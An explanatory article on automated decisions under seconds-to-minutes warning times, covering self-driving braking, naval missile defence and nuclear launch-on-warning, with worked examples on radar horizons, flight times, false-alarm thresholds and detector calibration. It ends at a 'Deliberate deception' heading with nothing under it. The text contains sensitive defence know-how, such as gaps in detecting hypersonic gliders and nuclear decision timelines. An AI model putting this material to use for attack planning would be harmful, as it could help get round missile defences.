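# AI decisions under short warning times in driving and military defence

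## What these decisions are and why machines make them

Drivers, ships' crews and nuclear commanders sometimes have only seconds or minutes to make a decision from incomplete data, and a wrong decision can kill people. Machines now make some of these decisions and influence many of the others. On the road, they brake or steer to avoid a collision. In military defence, they detect incoming aircraft and missiles, recommend a response and sometimes fire. The military machines range from systems that protect a single ship to the satellite and radar networks that would report a nuclear attack.

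On the morning of January 23, 2026, a driverless Jaguar belonging to Waymo was travelling at 17 mph past a queue of stopped cars near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last car in the queue and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV in front. The Jaguar braked, hit her near its right headlight and stopped almost at once. She reported minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, described this sequence in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Waymo added in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and that the car had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit her.

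The other case happened in the Red Sea on January 30, 2024, when a cruise missile fired by Houthi rebels in Yemen came within about a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely. US warships usually shoot such missiles down at least 8 miles away, and a defense official declined to tell Navy Times why this one got closer (*A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*, 2024). The ship's Phalanx, an automated radar-guided gun that can fire 4,500 rounds a minute, destroyed the missile. Carl Schuster, a former navy captain, told CNN that it was probably flying at about 600 mph and was some four seconds from the hull (Lendon, *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*).

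In both driving and military defence, speed and distance determine the warning time, which is the interval between the first usable sign of a threat and the last moment at which acting still helps. The data are also uncertain. Parked and queuing vehicles hide pedestrians who are then seen only once they are in the road, and a radar echo gives a crew an object's position and speed but no direct evidence of who sent it or why. A car can brake, swerve or carry on, and a ship can use a long-range interceptor, use a gun, or hold fire in case the object is harmless. In both cases, there is no second attempt if the choice is wrong.

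### Five steps from signal to action

Every decision of this kind passes through five steps, whether a person or a computer takes them: sense, identify, predict, choose, act.

Sensing means collecting raw signals, such as camera images, radar echoes or the heat of a rocket motor detected by a satellite. Identifying means working out what is producing them, such as whether it is a child or a blowing bag, or a missile or an airliner. Defence systems store the result as a track, a running estimate of one object's position, speed and identity. Predicting means estimating what the object will do over the next few seconds, since the child might stop halfway across the road or the missile might be heading for a different ship. Choosing means picking one of the actions still possible, and acting means carrying it out, which also takes time. Schuster thought, for example, that the Gravely's gun had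 fired for two or three seconds.

Crews go through the same sequence. Commander Jeremy Robertson, captain of the destroyer USS Carney, described it to reporters after nearly eight months of Houthi attacks (Nieberg, 2024, *USS Carney had 'seconds' to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*). His crew had to detect the missile, establish whether it was inbound and whether the ship could reach it, and then make sure that none of their people were on deck. This took "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds". In an early safety report, Waymo (2017) broke driving down in much the same way, into four questions: where am I, what is around me, what will happen next, and what should I do? To answer the first, its cars compare live sensor data with a detailed map the company made beforehand.

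A machine repeats the cycle many times a second, so a poor first estimate can improve as evidence comes in. But errors in each step carry over to the next. If the software mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, it may cause a crash even if it then predicts, chooses and brakes correctly.

*What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026), by Mary Cummings, an engineering professor and former navy pilot, sorts the 2023 crashes of self-driving cars in California by type. She attributes 10% to missed detections and 50% to "possible false detections", both of which are failures to sense or identify. Another 33% followed unexpected actions by other people, which is mostly a problem of prediction, and 7% came from bad plans based on a correct picture of the scene. The 50% figure is the least certain because it covers cars that braked hard and were then hit from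 behind, and some of them may have had a reason to brake.

### Why people hand these decisions over

Machines make these decisions mainly for speed. A practised crew on the Carney needed nine to 20 seconds, and the missile near the Gravely was about four seconds away. The number of threats also matters. Robertson recalled that his ship had to deal with 19 in one day, October 19.

US weapons policy allows for both reasons. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts weapons that protect bases or crewed ships from "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided that an operator supervises the weapons and they select equipment, rather than people, as targets.

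For cars, the argument rests on reaction time and attention. Waymo compared its car in Santa Monica with a reference driver, a computer model of an attentive, competent human. By the company's calculation, that driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph, more than twice the speed of the actual impact. Waymo has an interest in this result, and the comparison starts from the situation the car was already in, so it doesn't test whether the car should have approached more cautiously. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into that question, citing in its *ODI Resume* (2026) the nearby school, the drop-off hour and the other children nearby.

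### Warning, recommending and acting

People can hand a machine all five steps of a decision or only some of them. The machine's role may be to warn, to recommend or to act.

Some machines only warn. They sense, identify and perhaps predict, then leave the rest to people, as nuclear early-warning networks have traditionally done. Others, usually called decision-support systems, also analyse data and recommend an action, which a human must approve. Militaries have long used such software. In *Technology and tactics*, the engineers Assaad and Williams (2026) examine the effects of adding AI to it. They write that, to their knowledge, no state yet uses AI-enabled decision-support systems in deciding whether to resort to force, except indirectly, through intelligence work. Other machines act, completing all five steps themselves. Automatic emergency braking (AEB), a driver-assistance function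 that brakes when a crash looks imminent, does this in millions of ordinary cars.

In practice these roles overlap. Many cars sound an alarm first and brake only if the driver does nothing. A recommendation can also turn into a decision when nobody has time to question it. The Bavarian research institute bidt raises this worry about nuclear early warning in *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence*. It says the data behind an alarm are usually "vague, uncertain and incomplete", and staff with only minutes to respond can do little except believe the machine. This goes beyond automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite signs that it is wrong, because staff may have no time to notice the signs.

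### Who can stop the machine

A system with a human in the loop acts only after a person approves, while a system with a human on the loop acts unless a person stops it. The two can look identical on a calm day, with the same operator at the same screen, but if the operator hesitates, only the system with a human on the loop fires.

The Department of Defense calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets by itself, but is designed to let the operator step in "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". These two categories roughly match "in the loop" and "on the loop", according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. Some weapons run with no supervision after launch.

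The same hardware can be used with an operator in the loop or on the loop. Just Security gives the example of the Altius drone, which its maker, Anduril, has marketed as having an operator on the loop. Anduril's chief executive explained in 2023 that in the field an operator still makes the final decision on each target, which puts that person in the loop. US policy does not require a human in the loop, although officials often say it does, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which depend on the circumstances. President Trump ordered the Department to update the directive by early September 2026, as NOTUS reported in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The definitions given here come from the 2023 text.

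The standards body SAE International grades the automation of road vehicles from Level 0 to Level 5. For sudden conflicts, the most important difference is between Levels 2 and 3. Levels 0 to 2 are driver assistance. The car may steer, accelerate and brake, but a human is driving and has to watch the road the whole time. AEB is also driver assistance, since it acts for a moment and then returns control to the driver. From Level 3 upwards, the car has an automated driving system, which is hardware and software that do the whole driving task without relying on a human to step in at once. Waymo classes its cars as Level 4. According to the NTSB, a Level 4 system does all the driving within set areas or conditions and has to bring the car to a safe stop without help if something fails.

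The Santa Monica car therefore had nobody in the loop or on the loop when the girl appeared. According to the NTSB, a Waymo remote assistant in Michigan called 911 after the collision and later gave the car directions to the curb. Cummings argues that all self-driving today is really human-assisted driving, because every company depends on remote staff. That argument is fair for a car stuck at a confusing junction, but much weaker for an emergency that ends before remote staff could look at a screen.

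### Written rules and learned networks

Some of these machines follow rules that engineers wrote by hand. A simple braking rule might apply the brakes when the time to collision (the gap to an obstacle divided by the closing speed) falls below a set number of seconds. An air-defence rule might combine an object's speed, height and heading. Such a program does what its engineers specified, and another engineer can read it and see what triggered its action.

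The weakness of rules is that people have to write them in advance, for situations that don't fall into neat categories. Bidt notes that early-warning software has to judge qualities such as the brightness and size of a signal, which shade gradually from "does not apply" to "applies". A rule has to set a threshold somewhere in that range, and the right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error would be.

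Other machines use neural networks, which learn from examples. A neural network is a mathematical model with a very large set of adjustable numbers. In the most common form of training, as Assaad and Williams describe it, people first label the data, for instance by marking which images contain a pedestrian. The network produces an answer for each example, and a formula called a loss function measures how far that answer is from the goal. Training repeatedly adjusts the numbers to reduce the loss, without anyone writing down what a pedestrian looks like. The network's output is a statistical estimate, such as a 90% probability that a half-hidden shape is a child.

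This suits driving, where no list of rules could cover every way a child can look while stepping out from behind an SUV. Jones (2025) reported in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* that Waymo combines fast and slow AI models to predict what other road users will do. However, engineers cannot read the finished network the way they read a rule. A trained network will normally return the same output for exactly the same input, though critics often call such networks unpredictable. Engineers struggle to foresee how a network will respond to situations unlike those in its training data, and Cummings says the serious failures of self-driving cars occur in those situations.

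Many of the machines that make life-and-death decisions at short notice contain no machine learning, so they are AI only in the older, broader sense of the term. Cummings writes that the vast majority of AI in weapons today is rule-based. The Phalanx entered service in 1980, long before today's neural networks. Older automatic emergency braking (AEB) systems also follow rules, braking at thresholds that engineers set by hand.

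### Where driving and defence differ

Defence systems face opponents who want them to fail. The Department of Defense lists jamming, spoofing (feeding a sensor false signals) and decoys among the causes of weapon failure, and requires tests against adversaries who adapt. Pedestrians can be hard for a car to detect or predict, but they very rarely try to deceive it.

Real cases also occur at very different rates. NHTSA estimated that about 3,000 vehicles carried the version of Waymo's system involved in Santa Monica, and a fleet of that size routinely encounters people who step out or cut in. Warships in a conflict zone face fewer real threats. The Carney engaged Houthi weapons 51 times in eight months. The destroyer USS Spruance shot down 12 drones and four anti-ship missiles on a more recent deployment, according to Bahtic (2026), in *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle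 East*. Nuclear early-warning systems have never faced a real nuclear attack.

Finally, a car can usually slow down and stop as a cautious default. Stopping carries risks, especially from the driver behind, but it is seldom the worst thing to do. A ship under possible attack has no such default, because holding fire is safe only if the approaching object is harmless. The Department of Defense states that minimizing failures does not mean "never engaging targets". The problem is most severe under launch on warning, the practice of firing nuclear missiles on evidence of an incoming attack, before it lands. A government that waits may lose the missiles it meant to retaliate with, but launching on a false alarm would start a nuclear war.

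## How the available time is used up

A person or computer can use only part of the warning time to decide. Sensors take some of it to detect the threat, and some must be left for the response, because a car takes time to brake and an interceptor takes time to reach a missile.

### A car and a pedestrian

A car that has to stop keeps going at full speed until the brakes take hold, and only then slows down. The total distance it covers is:

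stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) when a pedestrian steps out 20 m ahead, and the car can brake at 8 m/s². Once braking starts, the car needs 12.1 m to stop, whoever is in control. If a driver needs 1.5 seconds to notice, decide and press the pedal, the car travels 20.8 m before braking starts and hits the pedestrian at full speed. If an automated system has a delay of 0.3 seconds, the car travels only 4.2 m before braking starts and stops after about 16 m in total. Both delays are illustrative, and researchers model human response times in much more detail.

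Speed matters as much as delay. At 30 km/h, the slow-reacting driver would stop in 17 m, before reaching the pedestrian. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so at 100 km/h even the fast-reacting system would need 57 m to stop, which is too far to avoid the pedestrian.

When the pedestrian steps out, the time to collision is 1.44 seconds (20 m at 13.9 m/s), but the time available for acting is shorter. The car needs 12.1 m to stop, so the brakes must take hold within the first 7.9 m, which the car covers in 0.57 seconds. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review of such measures, calls this interval the time to brake. It defines a corresponding time to steer, and uses "time to react" for the latest point at which at least one available manoeuvre would still avoid the collision. If the car in the example could move 1.5 m sideways at 6 m/s², it could start to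 swerve as late as 0.73 seconds after the pedestrian appeared, provided the space beside it was clear.

Braking after that point cannot prevent the collision but still makes it less severe. With a delay of one second, the car would hit the pedestrian at 35 km/h instead of 50. In Santa Monica, braking slowed the Waymo car from 17 mph to 6 mph before the collision. If the car braked at 8 m/s², this took about 0.6 seconds and just over 3 m, and it would have needed only about another half metre to stop completely.

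Time to collision also misses some dangers because it is calculated from predicted paths and is infinite if those paths don't cross. A child standing at the kerb therefore poses no danger by this measure until the child moves. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger et al., 2026) tested the measure on simulated crash scenes. It flagged only about 3% of the pedestrians labelled critical, although 99% of those it did flag were critical. Part of the shortfall comes from the paper's cautious labelling, which counts people who could reach the car's path as well as those who do. Still, a car that relies on this measure alone will often start reacting only once the pedestrian is moving into its path.

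### A ship and a low-flying missile

The curve of the Earth hides a low-flying missile from a ship's radar until it is fairly close. The missile comes into view at a distance of roughly 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height) kilometres, with both heights in metres. The formula allows for the slight downward bending of radar waves in the atmosphere. If the radar is 20 m above the water and the missile is at 5 m, the missile comes into view at about 28 km, however powerful the radar is. At 280 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, it covers that distance in about 100 seconds.

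The table shows one way a crew might spend that time. The durations are illustrative, and the interceptor flies at an average of 700 m/s.

| Step | Time taken | Missile's distance from the ship afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Radar detects the missile | 5 s | 26 km |
| System builds a track | 10 s | 23 km |
| Crew identifies the object | 20 s | 18 km |
| Captain orders fire and the interceptor launches | 10 s | 15 km |
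| Interceptor flies to the missile | 15 s | 11 km |

If the interceptor misses, the ship has just under 40 seconds to fire again or use its guns. But an interception at 11 km is closer than the 8 miles (13 km) at which US warships usually shoot such missiles down. If the crew fired after 20 seconds, the slower end of the range the Carney's captain gave for his own crew, the interceptor would meet the missile about 16 km from the ship.

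The margin disappears if the missile is faster. At 840 m/s, it would arrive 33 seconds after crossing the horizon, while the crew in the table was still identifying it. One remedy is to automate identification and firing, and another is to put the sensor on an aircraft. At 1,000 m, an aircraft could have the slower missile in view from about 140 km. If it passed the track to the ship, the ship would have around eight minutes, which is more time than a faster crew could save.

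### A nuclear attack

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly the 7,500 km from Russia's closest missile field to Washington, and 30 to 35 minutes over more typical distances, according to *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (Wright and Fetter, 2026). *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026) gives about 35 minutes for a 10,000 km flight. In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), Blair, a former missile launch officer, describes how the United States would use that time if it chose to launch on warning.

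| Minutes after Russian launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the rocket's hot plume |
| 4 | Warning teams report whether they have no, medium or high confidence in the threat |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officials notify the president and call advisers |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles and warning teams confirm the attack |
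| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–20 | The president gives an order and proves their identity, and the Pentagon transmits the order |
| 20–22 | Crews check the order, then target and unlock the missiles |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

Detection and assessment take four minutes, and assembling the conference and briefing the president take up to six more. The Congressional Research Service (2024) lists the Secretary of Defense, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military advisers among the participants, but some might not be reachable in time. Some militaries hope AI will speed up the assessment, but Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, argue that checking its output could use up the time it saves.

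Estimates of how long the president would have to decide range from two to 12 minutes. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows "at best 2-3 minutes" for weighing the options. Blair's timeline allows seven. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, reports expert estimates of less than ten, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) gives a maximum of 12. The estimates differ partly because they are measured from different points. The estimates of less than ten minutes start when officials notify the president, whereas Blair's seven minutes start after the briefing.

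The president may not have full information during those seven minutes. Wright and Fetter write that current US doctrine allows a launch on warning only if both satellites and ground radars have detected the attack. If the radars confirm it at minute 15, the president has two minutes left. Knight-Boyle points out that a president under this pressure might decide before the radar data arrive. No adviser can legally veto a launch order.

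The deadline exists because an attack could destroy the missiles in silos. Knight-Boyle writes that silo missiles can be launched as little as two minutes after crews receive an order, while submarines need about 15. In Blair's timeline, US submarines start firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, when the first warheads have already landed, and can still do so because they are hidden at sea. A president who waits may therefore lose the silo missiles but can still retaliate.

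Missiles from an enemy submarine can arrive much sooner. In a 2005 US test, a Trident missile reportedly flew 2,200 km in 11 to 12 minutes on a depressed trajectory, which is lower and faster than the usual arc. On Blair's schedule, the president would have finished the briefing only a minute or two before impact. Gronlund and Wright (1992), in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs*, calculated that existing submarine missiles on such trajectories could reach bomber bases up to about 2,000 km away in roughly the time bombers need to escape. They concluded that attacking hardened targets would require a manoeuvring warhead.

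### Whether hypersonic missiles shorten the warning

Hypersonic missiles are often cited as one reason why warning times are shrinking, for example in *KI in militärischen Frühwarnsystemen* (Bläsius and Siekmann, 2021). The term usually refers to weapons that manoeuvre through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound (Mach 5). The long-range versions are mostly gliders, which are accelerated by a rocket and then fly unpowered towards the target. Their speed is not new, since ordinary intercontinental warheads reach nearly Mach 20.

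In *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, Tracy and Wright (2021) simulated a glider and a ballistic warhead launched on identical rockets. Over intercontinental distances, the glider arrived slightly sooner than the warhead on its usual high arc, but later than the same warhead on a depressed trajectory. The glider's path is shorter than the high arc, but the air slows it. In the model, a glider that starts at 6 km/s loses half its speed over 6,000 km.

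A country can get a shorter flight from an ordinary missile by firing it on a lower, "depressed" trajectory. Wright and Fetter calculate that this would cut the 7,500 km flight to Washington from 30 minutes to 21 but reduce the payload by a fifth. They know of no public evidence that Russia or China has tested long-range missiles in this way. Gliders do save a little time compared with the trajectories that these countries are known to have tested.

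A hypersonic glider may leave a ship more time than a slow missile flying near the waves. Wright and Tracy (2023) estimate in *Hypersonic Weapons-Part 1* that a glider at Mach 5 flies about 26 km up, where the curve of the Earth hides it much less. If the ship's radar detected it at an illustrative 300 km, the crew would have 200 seconds. At Mach 10 they would have 100 seconds, the same as for the slow missile.

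Whether satellites can detect and track a glider after launch is more contested. They would see the launch itself as early as any other, because a glider uses the same kind of large rocket. The Mitchell Institute (2022) states that current US infrared satellites cannot detect or track gliders once they separate from their boosters. Tracy and Wright calculate that friction with the air makes a glider hot enough for those satellites to follow for nearly the whole glide. Their result depends on public estimates of the sensors' sensitivity, and detecting a signal does not guarantee reliable tracking. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *Why Hypersonic Missiles' Greatest Strength Also Makes Them Vulnerable* that the US Space Force plans more than 90 missile warning and tracking satellites in low orbit and 27 in medium orbit by the end of the decade. This suggests that the Space Force does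 not consider the existing satellites sufficient.

Ground radars give less warning of a glider than of an ordinary missile. They can confirm an ordinary missile attack about 20 minutes before impact. A glider flies so low that they can detect it only within a few hundred kilometres, and at 3 km/s it covers 500 km in under three minutes. If US doctrine requires radar confirmation, a glider attack could leave no time to launch the silo missiles. Leaders would then have to wait for the impact or act on satellite data alone.

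Gliders also make it harder to know the target, because they can turn. An ordinary warhead follows a predictable path once its rocket burns out, so computers can estimate early on where it will land. Tracy and Wright argue that the uncertainty about a glider's target has limits, because turning reduces its speed and range. By the time a glider became too cool for the newer satellites to see, it could reach only an area about the size of Pennsylvania. But that is near the end of the flight, after the president would have had to decide. In their model, the glide begins about ten minutes after launch, just as the president starts deliberating on Blair's timeline. The possible area is far larger then. Wright and Fetter give an example of a glider that could end up as much as 1,400 km to the side of its original course.

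## Telling a real threat from a false alarm

When a sensor detects something, a person or computer must decide whether it is a threat, usually from inconclusive data. Reacting to a threat that is not there is a false alarm, and failing to react to a real one is a miss. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, explains why reducing one of these errors usually increases the other.

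### Trading misses for false alarms

Many detection systems reduce their evidence to a single score, such as the strength of a radar echo or a neural network's confidence that a shape is a pedestrian. The system acts when the score passes its decision threshold. Real threats tend to score higher than harmless objects, but the scores overlap. For example, a distant missile can return a weaker echo than a nearby wave.

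Suppose harmless objects score 40 on average and real threats score 60, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. With a threshold of 50, the system misses 16% of the threats and reacts to 16% of the harmless objects. Lowering the threshold to 40 cuts the misses to about 2% but raises the false alarms to 50%, and raising it to 60 does the reverse.

Only better evidence reduces both errors at once. If a better sensor moved the average score of real threats to 80, a threshold of 60 would keep both errors at about 2%. *Better Decisions through Science*, by Swets, Dawes and Monahan, describes two separate ways to improve a decision, making the evidence more accurate and choosing a better threshold. Better evidence does not remove the need to choose a threshold. In *Scurich SDT project Final Report*, a study of security screening, Scurich (2022) notes that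 dangerous and harmless people will overlap on any predictive score, however accurate the algorithm.

Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, measured the trade-off between missed objects and false alarms for a camera. They took a common object detector and set its threshold so that it missed no more than about 20% of the objects in each kind of weather. The detector then produced between 1.6 and 6.2 false alarms per image in fog, rain, snow and sandstorms, and between 43 and 117 at night. Between 11% and 18% of objects produced no usable detection, so no threshold could have recovered them. These figures are much worse than a real automated car's would be, because the detector was trained on general photographs and processed only one image at a time.

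### When to act

The best threshold depends on how much each error costs. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, C_false the cost of acting on a false alarm, and C_miss the cost of failing to act on a real threat. Acting is a mistake only if the threat is false, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. Holding back is a mistake only if the threat is real, so its expected cost is p × C_miss. Acting is the better choice when:

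p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

which rearranges to:

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

This applies the general principle in Elkan (2001), *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, that the best decision has the lowest expected cost. Taylor and colleagues write the same rule using the number of false alarms a user would accept to avoid one miss. If that number is ten, the system should act when the probability of a real threat is at least 1 in 11, or about 9%.

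Each cost is how much worse the outcome is than it would have been with the right decision, so C_miss includes only the harm that acting would have prevented. The table applies the rule with invented costs.

| Decision | Cost of a false alarm : cost of a miss | Act if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| A car brakes for a possible pedestrian | 1 : 50 | 2% |
| A ship fires at a possible missile that might be a decoy | 1 : 200 | 0.5% |
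| A ship fires at a possible missile that might be an airliner | 1 : 1 | 50% |
| A government launches nuclear missiles on warning | 1,000 : 1 | 99.9% |

A 20% chance that a threat is real justifies braking a car but not launching a nuclear weapon. Braking unnecessarily usually causes no more than a jolt. A warship's threshold for firing at a possible missile depends on what else the object could be. Wasting an interceptor is acceptable to protect the crew, but shooting down an airliner could kill as many people as the missile would.

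The nuclear threshold is high because a mistaken launch would start a nuclear war, while a launch during a real attack would save only the missiles in silos and would not stop the incoming warheads. A government that relied more heavily on its silos would consider a miss worse. But even if it judged a false alarm only 20 times as bad as a miss, it would need to be more than 95% sure that an attack was real before launching.

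### Why most alarms about rare events are false

The probability that an alarm is real depends on both the sensor's error rates and the base rate, which is how often real threats occur among all the situations the system judges.

Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is 1 in 10 million. A sensor detects 99.9% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 100,000. All three figures are invented. Over 10 million days, there would on average be one attack, which the sensor would almost certainly detect, and 100 false alarms. Only one alarm in 101 would be real, or about 1%. Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

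p = (0.999 × 0.0000001) / (0.999 × 0.0000001 + 0.00001 × 0.9999999) ≈ 0.0099

The alarm is still strong evidence of an attack. It makes an attack about 100,000 times as likely as before, but the starting probability was tiny.

Such a sensor is also hard to test, because at this rate it would give a false alarm only about once every 270 years. A few decades without one would not show whether the true rate was ten times higher. Amoroso and colleagues make a similar argument about AI in nuclear warning, that high accuracy in tests does not rule out an occasional false detection.

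An alarm is more likely to be real in a crisis because the base rate of attacks is higher. If the daily chance of an attack rose to 1 in 10,000, an alarm from the same sensor would be real about 91% of the time. It is therefore reasonable to consider the political situation. But nobody has a record of past nuclear attacks to estimate that chance from, so the result depends heavily on a guess. Bläsius and Siekmann add that people in a crisis look for causal links between an alarm and other events, and may believe a false alarm because it came at a bad time.

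### When a second sensor helps

An alarm is more likely to be real if a second sensor confirms it. Suppose the second sensor errs 1 time in 1,000, whether or not there is an attack, and independently of the first. In peacetime, it would confirm the one real attack but, on average, only 0.1 of the 100 false alarms. An alarm from both sensors would then be real about 91% of the time (1 out of 1.1), which is a large improvement but still below the 99.9% in the table.

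If the second sensor repeated half of the first one's errors because of a shared cause, it would confirm 50 of the 100 false alarms, and an alarm from both sensors would be real only about 2% of the time (1 out of 51). Engineers could easily overlook this problem if they tested the second sensor alone, because the first sensor's false alarms are so rare that repeating half of them hardly changes the second sensor's overall error rate.

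Sensors that work on different physical principles are less likely to make the same error. Bläsius and Siekmann mention past false alarms caused by sunlight, moonlight and flocks of birds. A reflection that fools an infrared satellite should not produce a radar echo, and the satellite should not mistake birds detected by radar for a rocket plume. But if someone launches a harmless rocket, both sensors will correctly detect it, and their agreement does not show its purpose. A second sensor may also be unable to confirm a real attack, since Bläsius and Siekmann point out that manoeuvring missiles could avoid some sensors and that an attacker could jam others.

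Cars have the same problem at short range. A parked SUV can hide a child from both a camera and lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. If neither sensor detects a pedestrian, their agreement is weak evidence that the road behind the SUV is clear.

### Waiting for more evidence

Most systems can check a possible threat more than once. In sequential testing, a system updates the probability that the threat is real after each new piece of evidence. It acts if the probability reaches an upper boundary, dismisses the threat if the probability falls to a lower one, and otherwise collects more evidence.

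Suppose a car's software starts with a 1% probability that a shape ahead is a pedestrian, and a new camera image arrives every 0.1 seconds. Each image is four times as likely if the shape is a pedestrian as if it isn't, so each one multiplies the odds by four. The probability rises to 4%, 14%, 39%, 72% and then 91% after the fifth image. If the software is set to brake at 90%, the car brakes after half a second.

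A car travelling at 50 km/h towards a pedestrian 20 m away cannot wait that long, because its brakes must take hold within 0.57 seconds, as calculated earlier. If computing and building up brake pressure take 0.2 seconds of that, only three images arrive in time, and the software has to decide at a probability of 39%. With the costs in the table, it should brake, because 39% is far above the 2% threshold.

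The 90% boundary made sense only while waiting added little risk and might avoid an unnecessary stop. As the deadline approaches, there is less to gain from waiting, so the boundary should fall until it equals the cost rule's threshold at the last useful moment. A system with little warning time will therefore produce more false alarms than one with plenty, even if their sensors are equally good. In cars, these false alarms cause phantom braking, which is braking for no real hazard.

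However, the deadline does not justify acting on a probability below the threshold set by the harms in the table. If a president is only 95% sure of an attack when time runs out, that threshold implies that the right decision is not to launch.

This arithmetic also overstates the value of repeated looks if they share an error. A shadow that resembles a pedestrian in one image will probably resemble one in the next, so software that treated the images as independent would raise its estimated probability of a pedestrian too quickly.

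Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, tested repeated checks for detecting drone boats disguised as civilian craft. A camera identifies the type of boat and radar measures its movement. Every 60 seconds, software checks whether that type of boat would normally move that way, and it raises an alarm the first time the mismatch exceeds a cutoff. No tracks of real attacks are public, so Reifschneider added simulated attack runs to recorded civilian voyages and used the boats' own position reports in place of radar.

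The better of two checks flagged about 95% of direct approaches at moderate speed. Together, the two checks produced false alarms on 4.9% of civilian approaches overall and 12.3% of those by recreational boats. If 200 recreational boats approached a port in a day, its staff would have to deal with about 25 false alarms. When a simulated attack began close to the port, the better check typically gave a little over two minutes' warning.

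### Confidence scores that mislead

The cost rule requires a probability, and a neural network's confidence score may not be one. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of object detection in new settings, calls a detector calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. Of the detections that score 0.8, for example, about 80% should be correct. A system with an overconfident detector will act on weaker evidence than its designers intended, and one with an underconfident detector will ignore threats. According to the review, detectors often become poorly calibrated in conditions unlike those in their training data.

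Taylor and colleagues found that settings chosen in one condition can fail in another. They used clear daytime images to set a threshold at which the detector should miss at most 20% of objects, but at night it missed 28% to 36%. They also trained a second model to convert the detector's output into probabilities. On new images from the same driving dataset, the probabilities were wrong by about 0.1 percentage points on average. But in fog, detections given a probability of around 9% were real 17% of the time, so a car with a 9% threshold would have discarded some detections it should have acted on.

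A well-calibrated detector can still miss objects. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime scenes and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. For one detector, DETR, confidence differed from accuracy by an average of 44 percentage points in clear weather and 58 at night. For the three YOLO detectors, the average gap stayed within 3 points in all conditions.

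Yet at night, the standard accuracy scores of all five detectors fell by 50% to 63%. The most accurate, a YOLO model, found 55% of the people in the clear test images but only 36% at night. Some of the drop may have causes other than darkness, since the clear and adverse images came from different datasets. The calibration figures look reassuring because they cover only the objects a detector reports and leave out the pedestrians it misses.

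Engineers can adjust a network's scores after training, but this can also fail when conditions change. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) tested a network that predicts danger from camera images. In familiar conditions, the network ranked a randomly chosen positive case above a negative one 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure fell to 68% in darkness and 77% with blurred images. Standard adjustments made the scores more reliable but worked less well in these conditions. Also measuring how unusual each input was gave better results, and *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) reports a similar improvement for detectors that use cameras or lidar.

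Published evidence on military sensors is more limited. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) notes that learned radar detectors tend to become overconfident when the echoes differ from their training data. *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) tested calibration methods on radar images from a military target-recognition dataset. Two established methods helped little or made the confidence scores less reliable.

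### Objects missing from the training data

A conventional classifier can only choose among the categories it has learned. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) shows a network labelling an armchair in the road as road surface. According to *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), unknown objects are dangerous because a detector may mistake them for something familiar or ignore them altogether. The paper criticises a widely used benchmark for not penalising the second error.

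Li and colleagues trained a network to flag unfamiliar objects in lidar scans and tested it on *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (2025), a dataset of road hazards such as chairs, buckets and surfboards. Their method reached an average precision of 61%, more than ten times the previous best result. Average precision is higher when a method finds more hazards and flags fewer normal points.

The network is still far from reliable enough to trigger emergency braking by itself. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the points on hazards, it also flagged 3.3% of normal points. Because hazard points are rare, most flagged points would be false alarms. If a scan had 100,000 points and 100 of them lay on a hazard, the network would flag 95 of those and about 3,300 normal ones, so fewer than 3% of the flags would be correct. Grouping neighbouring points into objects should remove many scattered errors,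 but when measured by object, the method correctly identified only about 26% of the hazards.

### Deliberate deception

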